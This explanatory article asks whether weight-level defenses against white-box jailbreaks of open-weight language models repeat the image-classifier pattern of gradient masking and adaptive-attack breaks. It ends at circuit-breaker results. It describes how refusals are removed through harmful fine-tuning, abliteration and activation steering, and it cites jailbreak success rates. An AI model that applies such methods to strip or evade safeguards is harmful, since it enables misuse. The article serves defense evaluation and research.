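# Weight-level defenses against white-box jailbreaks, and whether they repeat the adversarial robustness arms race

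## White-box attacks, gradients and open weights

A weight-level defense is a safeguard that a developer builds into a language model's weights before release, without relying on a filter or monitor around the model. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how a model turns a prompt into an answer. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download the model, run it privately and alter it. Open-weight release benefits research and privacy, but it also gives people who may want to remove the safeguards direct access to them. Researchers have proposed dozens of these safeguards in the past several years, according to *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing them.

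Earlier work on image classifiers gives reason for caution about language-model defenses. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers published many defenses against attackers who alter a picture slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (Bender, Li and colleagues, 2020) lists a number of these defenses and reports that later attacks had defeated most of them. Many had made the attacker's usual search fail without removing the weakness, so tests that relied on that search gave good scores to models that were about as easy to fool as before. Judging whether language-model defenses are repeating this pattern requires knowing how the search works, and in both fields it nearly always uses gradients.

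### Gradients and step size

Training a neural network starts from a loss, a single number that measures how bad the network's output is. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises when that weight goes up a little and the others stay put. Moving every weight against its slope lowers the loss, provided the move is small enough, and gradient descent repeats that move many thousands of times:

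$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L(w)$ is its gradient at the current weights, and $\eta$ is the step size (also called the learning rate), chosen by whoever runs the training. Software computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the network, which takes roughly as much computation as running the network a few times.

Suppose a model has one weight, $w$, and its loss is $(w-3)^2/2$, which is lowest at $w=3$ and has slope $w-3$. At $w=0$ the slope is $-3$, so a step size of 0.5 moves $w$ to 1.5. The next two steps move it to 2.25 and 2.625, each halving the remaining error. A step size of 1 would reach 3 in one step. With a step size above 2, each step overshoots 3 by more than the previous error, so $w$ gets further from 3 every time.

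A language model's basic loss is low when the model gives high probability to the text in its training data. Refusal training applies the same update to different examples. Developers collect harmful requests, decide what a proper refusal looks like, and push the weights towards it by training the model to imitate refusals or by rewarding them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the pretraining data for two open-weight models and then, in later training, taught them to refuse illicit requests.

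Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, using the same update rule. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources this takes by freezing the original weights and training only a small add-on for each weight matrix it adapts. Each add-on is the product of two thin matrices.

### What an attacker can change

In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients. Bender and colleagues also give their white-box attacker the training data. People who download an open-weight model usually lack that data, but they can compute gradients on their own examples. The attacker can take gradients with respect to any number that feeds into the output, not only the weights.

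With an image classifier the attacker leaves the weights alone, computes the slope of the loss for every pixel value, and goes uphill, so that the classifier gets worse at this one picture. The simplest version is a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big)$$

Every pixel value in the picture $x$ moves by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its slope. A 224 by 224 color picture has about 150,000 of these values. Because all the changes are in the damaging direction, they can add up to a large change in the output even if each is invisible. Projected gradient descent, the standard stronger attack, takes many smaller steps and after each one pulls the picture back to within $\varepsilon$ of the original.

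Prompts are harder to optimize with gradients because they consist of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't be changed by small amounts. An attacker can still use the gradient to roughly rank which substitutions look promising, but then has to test them.

Internal activations, the numbers a model computes between prompt and answer, are also continuous. Someone running the model can steer it by adding to them or erasing a component of them mid-computation. Hossain and colleagues' suite includes an attack that perturbs these internal representations until the model produces a harmful completion. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) cites other researchers who used such steering to extract information that a developer had tried to make the model forget.

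The remaining attacks change the weights. In harmful fine-tuning, the attacker runs the developer's own procedure with the examples reversed, training the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers until it stops refusing. Dombrowski and colleagues built a training set of only 51 pairs for this, and Hossain and colleagues cite several papers in which a handful of examples sufficed. Fine-tuning on innocuous data can also erode refusals, even without an attacker. Another method needs no training. Researchers found a direction in a model's activations associated with refusing, and edited the weights so that they no longer add anything along it. Hobbyists call the result an "abliterated" model. Dombrowski and colleagues found that this edit degraded the model's answers to harmless open-ended questions less than fine-tuning did.

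Tampering means changing a released model's weights or activations to weaken its safeguards. A white-box jailbreak is any use of white-box access, through prompts, activations or weights, to make a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests.

It is not fully settled why refusals are so easy to remove, but one measurement suggests that refusal training mostly reduces compliance and leaves a model's hazardous knowledge intact. Dombrowski and colleagues estimated a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying its accuracy on multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge by the rate at which it complies with dangerous requests. They compared this product before and after removing the safeguards from Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models of between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters. The gap widened with model size, as one would expect if larger models know more and restoring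 compliance makes that knowledge available. The estimate is crude, as they acknowledge, because answering multiple-choice questions is very different from giving usable instructions.

### Why only the weights are left

A company that serves a model through its own interface has other safeguards. It can screen prompts and answers with separate filters, watch for patterns of misuse, and close accounts. All of these depend on someone controlling the user's access to the model. A person running a downloaded copy can leave out the filters and has no account to lose. The UK's AI Security Institute makes the same distinction in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It also describes refusal training, one of the techniques still available for open models, as "often easily reversible" by people who have the weights. Hossain and colleagues point out that defenses that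 supervise a customer's fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards also assume a provider who controls the process.

Any protection an open-weight model has must therefore be in the weights at release, and it has to last because the developer cannot recall the file. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the gpt-oss models past their refusals, and that the company would have no way to add mitigations or revoke access. Before releasing the larger model, OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned it in-house, in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity, and its safety advisory group concluded that even the altered version fell short of the company's threshold for "High" capability. The case for release therefore relied on the model's limited capabilities and assumed its refusals would be lost. That argument gets weaker as open models improve. AISI estimated that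 the leading open-weight models in mid-2026 trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

Models stripped of their refusals are already common. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, reports more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, up from about 600 in 2024. Automated tools have cut the work of stripping a model to a few minutes in some cases. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) reports more than 6,500 models there tagged as abliterated, uncensored or similar in July 2026. These figures count uploads, and how much the models are used is unknown because they run on private machines.

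Attackers don't always need to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI between 64% and 100% of the time. The testers work for Anthropic, a competitor, and complain that Zhipu released the model without meaningful safeguards. The result is evidence about ordinary open models and has little bearing on defenses designed to withstand tampering.

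### Two attackers with different limits

The image attacker has to keep the change small because, as Bender and colleagues explain, an attacker with no bound could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the classifier would be right to change its label. So researchers fixed a maximum perturbation, $\varepsilon$ in the formula above, and asked whether any picture within that distance of the original fools the model. This rule is artificial, but it makes the question precise, and the set of allowed pictures does not depend on how the attacker searches for one that fools the model.

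An attacker who holds a language model's weights faces no comparable constraint. They can change the weights by any amount, and nobody inspects the result for signs of alteration. But the attack still takes data, computing time, skill and patience, and the model must remain capable afterwards, because one that agrees to every request and then produces gibberish is useless. Hossain and colleagues' benchmark therefore counts only attacks that reduce the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by at most 10%. When they dropped this condition, the attacks produced models that rated as very harmful on the compliance metric but may have lost the ability to do real harm.

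There is also a limit to how costly a defense needs to make tampering. Once tampering costs more than stripping the safeguards from a different model or training a new one, the defense has done all that a defense of one model can do. No defense could meet the stricter standard that no change to the weights ever brings the behavior back, because an attacker with unlimited means can overwrite every weight.

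### Robust or masked

An attack budget is what an evaluation allows the attacker: so many training steps, so much data and compute, so many retries. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a harmful answer. With a budget $B$ and a highest tolerable success rate $\tau$, the distinction that matters for all of these defenses is short to write down:

- A model is **robust** at budget $B$ if every attack within $B$ has a success rate of at most $\tau$.
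- A model is **masked** at budget $B$ if some attack within $B$ exceeds $\tau$, but the usual gradient search fails to find it.

An ordinary undefended model is neither robust nor gradient-masked, because the usual search breaks it. In gradient masking, as Bender and colleagues describe it, successful perturbations still exist but the attacker has difficulty finding them. They say that telling this apart from a real improvement in robustness is "nontrivial". One clue they mention is that an attack without access to the weights does better than an attack with it. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner gave the name "obfuscated gradients" to masking that a defense's own design produces, and sorted it into three types.

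The one-weight model from earlier shows how little it takes to mask a weakness. Suppose that $w=0$ is the released model and that $w=3$ is the setting at which harmful answers return. An attacker who fine-tunes with a step size of 0.5 gets to within 1% of the target in seven steps. Now let the developer rewrite the weight as $w=100u$ and publish $u$ instead. The function is unchanged: for every input the model gives exactly the answer it gave before. The loss, as a function of the number the attacker can now adjust, is

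$$L(u) = \tfrac{1}{2}(100u-3)^2, \qquad L'(u) = 100\,(100u-3)$$

At $u=0$ the slope is $-300$, so the usual step size of 0.5 moves $u$ to 150 and $w$ to 15,000. The next step moves $w$ to about minus 75 million. An evaluator would see the loss diverge and the model stop working, and might well report that the model resists fine-tuning.

It doesn't. Substituting $100u$ for $w$ multiplied the curvature of the loss by $100^2$, so the step size has to shrink by a similar factor. With a step size of 0.0001, the first update takes $u$ to 0.03, which is exactly $w=3$, and the attack succeeds in one step. The weakness was still there, and the attack had failed only because the default step size was too large. Scaling the other way, with $w=u/100$, divides the curvature by $100^2$. Training at the old step size then takes about 14,000 steps to halve the error, which a much larger step size fixes.

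In this example, the defense only forces the attacker to find a new step size. Trying 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 takes five short runs. An attacker who can read the weights may not even need these runs, since they can measure the curvature directly or divide out the factor of 100. A real network has billions of weights, and a defense might stretch some directions and squeeze others so that no single step size suits them all. That would make the attack harder, but how much harder is an empirical question that the toy example can't settle.

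Attacks on weights add a complication that the image literature mostly avoided. For images, the budget limits only the size of the change. By convention, search effort doesn't count, so an adversarial image within $\varepsilon$ counts against the defense however long it took to find. For weights, the search itself uses up the attacker's budget. If a defense made every possible search exceed that budget, the model would be robust by the definition given here, even if it still contained the dangerous knowledge. If the defense made only the default search exceed the budget, the model would be masked, but an evaluator who ran only that search couldn't distinguish it from a robust one.

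A claim of resistance is therefore only about as reliable as the attack search used to test it. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which observed that papers on tampering defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of adversarial fine-tuning steps, whereas testing by outside teams supports only several hundred. For their own benchmark, Hossain and colleagues ran an automated search of 40 trials over the attack's settings for each pairing of attack and model. The 21 models included five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with weights from the defenses' original developers. All 21 were vulnerable to at least one of nine attacks, with worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, within the 10% limit on lost capability. This is strong evidence against robustness at a modest attack budget, but weaker evidence of masking,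 because a defense that never stopped the default attack would get the same score.

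## Image-classifier defenses that adaptive attacks broke

Defensive distillation, an early defense for image classifiers, had very strong reported results, but it failed in a way that a few lines of arithmetic can explain. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) tested it on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (color photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks). Their attack altered a limited number of pixels to make the classifier give a chosen wrong answer. The defense reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10.

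Papernot and colleagues credited the improvement to smaller gradients, which in some settings had shrunk by a factor of $10^{30}$. They reasoned that if changing a pixel barely changes the output, small alterations should do little harm. But a gradient describes how the output behaves only very close to one image, and it can be tiny merely because of how the output is scaled.

### How distillation made the gradient vanish

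A classifier computes a score for each class and then turns the scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score for class $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a constant normally set to 1. A high temperature shrinks the differences between scores, which makes the probabilities more even.

Defensive distillation trains two networks of the same size. The first trains at a high temperature $T$, up to 100, and the developers record the probability it gives each label for every training picture. A handwritten 7 might get 80% for "seven" and 20% for "one". The second network learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature. The developers set $T$ back to 1 when they deploy the second network.

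During training the softmax divides every score by 100, so the network must produce scores about 100 times larger than usual to make confident predictions. Setting $T$ back to 1 removes the division but leaves the large scores. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured the average size of the scores at 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

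Suppose there are only two classes, and the correct one leads by 1.1 in an ordinary network and therefore by 110 in a distilled one. The wrong class then gets a probability of about $e^{-110}$, or $1.7 \times 10^{-48}$. The smallest positive number that the usual 32-bit format can hold is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. With $p_2$ as the probability of the wrong class, the slope of the loss for a pixel value $x$ is

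$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \frac{p_2}{T}\left(\frac{\partial z_2}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial z_1}{\partial x}\right)$$

The bracketed term measures how much this pixel helps the wrong class relative to the right one, which is what the attacker wants to know. Distillation leaves this term intact, but it is multiplied by $p_2$, which is now zero. Every pixel therefore appears to have no effect, and the attack has no direction to follow.

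Dividing the scores by 100 before the softmax brings the gap back to 1.1 and $p_2$ up to about 0.25. The slope is no longer zero, and it points in the same direction as it would have if the developer hadn't changed the scale. Since dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change which is largest, a picture that fools the rescaled network also fools the real one. As with publishing $u$ instead of $w$ in the one-weight model, the developer changed the scale, and an attacker who can see the scale can undo the change.

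Carlini and Wagner made this division and two small changes to how the attack chose pixels, which raised the attack's success rate on MNIST at temperature 100 from 0.45% to 96.4%. It altered 36 pixels on average. Against an undefended network, it succeeded 86% of the time and altered 45. The comparison is not quite fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it gives no evidence that distillation made the classifier harder to fool.

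The same two researchers introduced stronger attacks, based on the raw scores, in a longer follow-up paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). These attacks succeeded against distilled networks every time, under all three measures of the size of the change to the image. In the original distillation experiments, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 had cut attack success on MNIST from 91% to 0.5%. With a better attack, the correlation between temperature and the size of the change needed to fool the network was $-0.05$, so raising the temperature had only made the old attacks fail more often.

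Distillation may have had some value. Under one of the three measures, the average change needed for an attack to succeed on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.33 to 0.60, a real difference but far short of the original claims. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) had reported that the defense also stopped the single-step gradient attack, and that attack still failed after the scores were divided. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* does not explain why. An evaluator who tried only the single-step attack, even with the right correction, would have concluded that distillation worked.

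Other researchers tried to detect altered pictures instead of classifying them correctly. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten such detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*.

### Three ways to break a gradient

By 2018 it was standard to test a defense against attacks that take many gradient steps, and some new defenses appeared to survive them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses that the ICLR machine-learning conference had accepted that year, all of them claimed to be robust to white-box attacks. It excluded two defenses with mathematical proofs and one claimed to be secure only against attackers without the weights.

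Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, staying within the maximum perturbation that each defense's authors had chosen. One of the seven was a statistic for detecting adversarial images, which its authors said they had not intended as a defense. Excluding it leaves six of eight, a similar proportion.

In the simplest cases, the defense contains a step with no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this a shattered gradient. For example, thermometer encoding, by Buckman and colleagues, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slightly brighter pixel usually gives the same row, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the few points where a digit flips.

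Buckman and colleagues knew that ordinary gradient descent would not work on the encoded pictures, so they designed an attack for them. The classifier kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when this attack could change each pixel by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% with an attack that uses the real encoding to compute the classifier's answer, but computes the gradient through a smooth ramp that roughly follows the encoding's steps.

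They call this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. It is especially easy when the defense cleans up the picture with some function $g$ before passing it to a classifier $f$. The cleaned picture should resemble the original, so the attacker can treat $g$ as if it did nothing, but only when computing slopes:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla f \ \text{evaluated at}\ g(x)$$

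Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps, but the errors matter little over many steps. The approximation can't produce a false success, because the attacker still checks the final picture against the complete defense. Replacing $g$ in both directions, so that the attack never runs the real cleaning step, worked much less well and failed completely against one defense.

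Randomized defenses cause a different difficulty, which Athalye and colleagues call stochastic gradients. Xie and colleagues defended a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by resizing each picture to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and placing it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame. That gives about 12,500 possible versions of each picture. A gradient computed for one version shows how to fool the classifier on it, but the defense will probably use another. When Xie and colleagues attacked a small fixed set of versions, the classifier kept 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible".

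The attacker does not need to deal with every version separately. If $t$ is a random transformation, the gradient of the average result equals the average of the gradients, and a modest sample estimates it well enough:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

This method, called Expectation over Transformation, reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the picture wrong ten times out of ten. Another randomized defense switches off some of the network's internal units at each run. Averaging ten gradients per step was enough to reduce its accuracy to 0%. Its developers had tested it with a single gradient step.

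Some defenses combined both obstacles. Guo and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet pictures from randomly chosen pixels or from patches of clean photographs, and their best versions kept over 60% accuracy. An attack that combined the substitute backward pass with averaging reduced that accuracy to zero.

Backpropagation multiplies slopes together layer by layer, so in a very long computation the gradient tends to explode to an enormous value or vanish to nearly zero. Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, creates such a computation using a generator, a network $G$ that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a realistic handwritten digit. To classify a picture, the defense runs gradient descent to find the $z$ whose digit $G(z)$ looks most like the picture, then classifies $G(z)$ instead of the original. The generator is meant to draw only realistic digits, so any adversarial change should be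 lost. An attacker who wants the gradient of the whole procedure has to differentiate through every step of that search. When Samangouei and colleagues tried this, the attack fooled their strongest model less than 5% of the time, even with no limit on how much it could change the picture.

In principle, the attacker can get around this with a change of variables, writing $x = G(z)$ and searching over $z$ instead of over pictures $x$. Every candidate is then a picture the generator can produce, so a perfect version of the inner search would return it unchanged, and the attacker only has to differentiate through $G$ once. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits of this kind for every picture they tried, with changes about 1.46 times as large as an undefended classifier required.

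That defeats an idealized Defense-GAN. The real one searches imperfectly and tends to move those digits somewhere else, which undoes the attack. Against the real system, the substitute backward pass was only a partial break, leaving 55% accuracy. Some of the protection seems to have come from the imperfect search, and the 2018 paper doesn't settle whether a better attack would remove it. The substitute backward pass did much better against PixelDefend, which uses a similar idea on CIFAR-10, cutting accuracy to 9%. PixelDefend's developers had reported 46% accuracy and dismissed attacks on the full system because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required.

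In all of these cases, the adversarial images had existed from the start, within the distance that the developers had specified. Athalye and colleagues also reject the argument that a defense achieves something by slowing the search for such images. They write that if two models are equally robust but one takes ten seconds to attack and the other takes one, the slower one is no more robust. That holds for image classifiers, where by convention search effort doesn't count, but a large enough slowdown would matter for attacks on weights.

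### Thirteen defenses with no common weakness

The 2018 paper listed warning signs of masked gradients, and researchers began testing more carefully. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) put the share of defenses that had faced one at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then took thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and circumvented all of them.

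Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate a range of ideas, so breaking all of them does not show how often defenses fail in general. They published results for every defense they selected, and the developers of twelve confirmed that the attacks worked. Their description of the earlier testing is a little generous, because by their own account three of the papers contained no real adaptive evaluation. The developers of the other ten had tried adaptive attacks, but those attacks missed something.

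They missed very different things, as seven of the cases show. The figures are accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, except in the last row.

| Defense | Why the developers' attack fell short | What worked | Developers' attack | Better attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity | It stopped after 10 steps | Larger steps, more of them, restarts, then a different type of attack | 48.4% | 0% |
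| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | The network's output jumps, so each slope holds only over a tiny distance | Averaging slopes over 20,000 random nearby points | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Max-Mahalanobis training loss | It pursued a loss that suited this network badly | Steering the network's features straight to another class's target | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | Stacked logarithms made the gradient numerically unstable | Leaving out the final operations | 57% | under 5% |
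| ME-Net | It ignored the defense's randomness when computing gradients | Averaging over 40 random draws per step | 35% | 15% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | It spent effort on detectors that did not matter | Aiming at one class and its detector at a time | 30% | 11% |
| *The Odds are Odd* (a detector) | Its pictures had unusual confidence levels | Matching the scores of a normal picture of another class | 71.4% detected | 0% detected |

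The ensemble-diversity case is uncomfortable because the defense had no mechanism for hiding gradients and still broke. It combined several networks trained to disagree about the less likely classes. Tripling the attack's step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, so changing one number removed about half of the reported robustness, much as in the one-weight model. Running 50 steps lowered accuracy to 20%, and 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Three restarts per picture brought it to 7%, and an attack that starts from a badly distorted picture and works back towards the original eliminated what was left.

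Knowing how earlier defenses were broken did not reliably help attackers break new ones. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the max-Mahalanobis defense produced scores resembling those of defensive distillation, with the largest near 0 and the rest near $-200$. They divided the scores by a constant, the old remedy for defensive distillation, but accuracy under attack only fell from 24% to 18%. The network classifies a picture by computing a list of features and finding which class's fixed target is nearest, so they discarded the usual loss and directly minimized the distance to a wrong class's target, which worked almost every time.

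The ME-Net paper tested its defense with the substitute backward pass from 2018. This was sensible because ME-Net deletes random pixels and fills them back in, and the filling-in step has no usable gradient. But because the deletions are random, the attack also needed to average gradients over many of them at each step, and the paper restarted the attack several times instead. The substitute backward pass had broken an earlier defense, but without averaging it made ME-Net look more robust than it was.

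For an attack to work, its loss has to reflect the attacker's goal, its gradients have to be informative, and its settings have to let it converge. A defense can interfere with any of these, deliberately or not, and fixing one problem doesn't fix the others. For example, averaging over random draws doesn't help against a deterministic network when the attack only needs a larger step size. Tramèr and colleagues state an informal theorem that for any given attack, it is possible to build a defense that stops it but isn't robust. Testing a new defense with an attack that broke earlier ones is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

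Breaking the thirteen defenses required no new techniques. The successful attacks were mostly simpler than the ones the developers had tried. The attackers read each defense's code, guessed which part was stopping attacks, and tested the guess. One group of developers had tested its defense with an attack that combined four goals in a single loss, with almost no weighting between them. The attack also used raw gradients instead of their signs. Gradient magnitudes in that network ranged from about 1 down to $10^{-5}$ or less, depending on the network's confidence, so the attack barely changed many of the images.

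Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, released in 2020, automates part of this. It runs four attacks in sequence: two forms of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step sizes, one that looks for the nearest misclassified image, and a random search that uses no gradients. Together they cover several of the failures in the table without manual tuning. Croce and Hein had tested AutoAttack on four of the same thirteen defenses, and it only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. It also can't be applied directly to many of the others, such as those that reject suspicious images. A bad AutoAttack score is good evidence that a defense has failed, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it works if the defense does something unusual to its gradients.

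### What survived

Two of the nine defenses in the 2018 study held up, and both were forms of adversarial training. The version by Madry and colleagues is the standard one. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that give a low average loss over the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst picture near each training picture:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

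In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss $\ell$ the most without moving any pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$. In the outer minimization, the developer adjusts the weights so that the network still gives the altered picture its correct label $y$. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so Madry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent. Each training update first attacks the current network, then trains it to label the resulting pictures correctly.

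Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for Madry and colleagues' defense on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 0.031$, and none of their techniques brought it below the accuracy originally claimed. Gradient attacks succeeded on many images, as expected for a network whose gradients still help an attacker. The other defense that held up, by Na and colleagues, had a much weaker claim, with about 15% accuracy at half that perturbation.

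Adversarial training is much slower than ordinary training because it attacks every picture at every update, and in 2018 it was hard to do on ImageNet. A network trained against small changes to every pixel also gains only limited protection against other kinds of change.

Adversarial training also needs a strong inner attack. If the attack can't find images that fool the network, training has nothing to correct, and the network may learn to obstruct the attack's search instead of becoming robust. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training raised reported accuracy to 80%, but Athalye and colleagues brought it down to 30%, well below adversarial training alone. ME-Net combined with adversarial training ended at 32%, while the same network without ME-Net would have scored over 40%. In both cases the extra defense weakened the attack used in training, which made adversarial training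 less effective.

Certified defenses avoid the question of whether the attack was strong enough, because they come with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed into its standard form in 2019, is the best known. It adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy, and reports the class with the most votes. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the winning class has a probability $p$ above one half of winning on a noisy copy, then the answer can't change for any picture within a distance

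$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The intuition is that moving a wide cloud of noise by a short distance leaves most of it where it was. A class that wins on 99% of the original cloud can't lose its majority on the shifted one.

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is 0.58, measured as straight-line distance over all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Changing every value by $8/255$, the usual limit in tests of adversarial training, moves the image 1.74, so this guarantee would not cover it. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the copies harder to classify. In practice, the developer estimates $p$ from a large sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

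Smoothing is random, as were several of the defenses that attacks broke in 2018. Xie and colleagues relied on the attacker not being able to handle the randomness. The proof for smoothing is about the vote itself, so it holds for any attacker, including one who averages over the noise perfectly.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) drew on this history when they set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, scored mainly with AutoAttack. They generally accept only defenses with nonzero gradients, no randomness and no inner optimization loop, which excludes the main sources of all three kinds of obfuscated gradient. They make exceptions for defenses with proofs, and they invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks so that the leaderboard can list the best known robustness estimate for each model.

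As of October 2024, the leading CIFAR-10 entry was a model by Bartoldson and colleagues. It correctly classified 93.68% of unaltered pictures and 73.71% under attack, where each pixel value could change by up to $8/255$. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure of 75.28% for a competing model, MeanSparse, which Croce and colleagues list at 73.10%. A stronger attack on MeanSparse may explain the difference, but neither source confirms this.

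The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, according to Bunzel, so the leading robust model trails by nearly six percentage points. The 98 robust models that Bunzel examined under this kind of attack averaged 12 points below the best ordinary classifier and 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or similar design.

Accuracy under attack has risen from 47% in the 2018 study to about 74%, although the testing methods differ somewhat. The leaderboard lists intermediate scores of 59.5% for a 2019 model, 65.9% for one from 2020, and 71.1% for one from 2023. Nearly all of this gain came from better adversarial training, with larger networks and more training pictures, many of them artificially generated. An attacker can still make the best model misclassify about a quarter of the pictures with changes too small for most people to notice, even though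 the task has only ten possible answers.

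## Circuit breakers

Adversarial training was the main image defense to survive, but it took a lot of computation and gave only limited protection against kinds of attack it had not trained on. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed targeting the model's internal states instead of training against attacks. They reasoned that whatever form a jailbreak takes, the model has to pass through certain states to write a harmful answer, so if training disrupts those states, the form of the attack shouldn't matter. They called the approach "attack-agnostic" and reported that it held up against attacks it had never seen.

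### Rerouting harmful activations

Representation rerouting starts with a refusal-trained model and a frozen copy of it. It uses two sets of text. One contains harmful requests and answers written by an uncensored model. The other, the retain set, contains ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous. Training runs both models on the same text and compares their activations at two layers.

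On harmful text, the loss is the cosine similarity between the original activation $a$ and the new one $a'$, cut off at zero:

$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{a \cdot a'}{\|a\|\,\|a'\|}\right)$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original activation were $(3, 4)$, then $(4, -3)$ would bring the loss to zero, because $3 \times 4 + 4 \times (-3) = 0$. The cutoff keeps the loss at zero past a right angle, so pushing the activation further doesn't reduce it. The later layers learned to process activations like $(3, 4)$, so they can do little with the replacement, and the text tends to become incoherent fragments.

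On the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two activations, which keeps ordinary behavior in place:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \|a - a'\|$$

Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two loss terms. At the start, all the weight is on rerouting, and the weight shifts gradually until both terms count equally. Llama-3 usually refuses harmful requests, so the researchers removed the requests from its harmful training examples and kept only the answers. Otherwise, training might have disrupted the refusals instead of the harmful content.

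The whole procedure trains a LoRA add-on for 150 steps, which took 20 minutes on one GPU. An intervention this small is unlikely to erase what the model knows about dangerous subjects.

### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested the method with HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks that includes a classifier to judge the answers. They also checked the classifier's judgments by hand. The table gives attack success rates in percent, before and after rerouting.

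| Attack | Mistral-7B before | Mistral-7B after | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Gradient-guided text (GCG) | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Prompts refined by another language model (PAIR) | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
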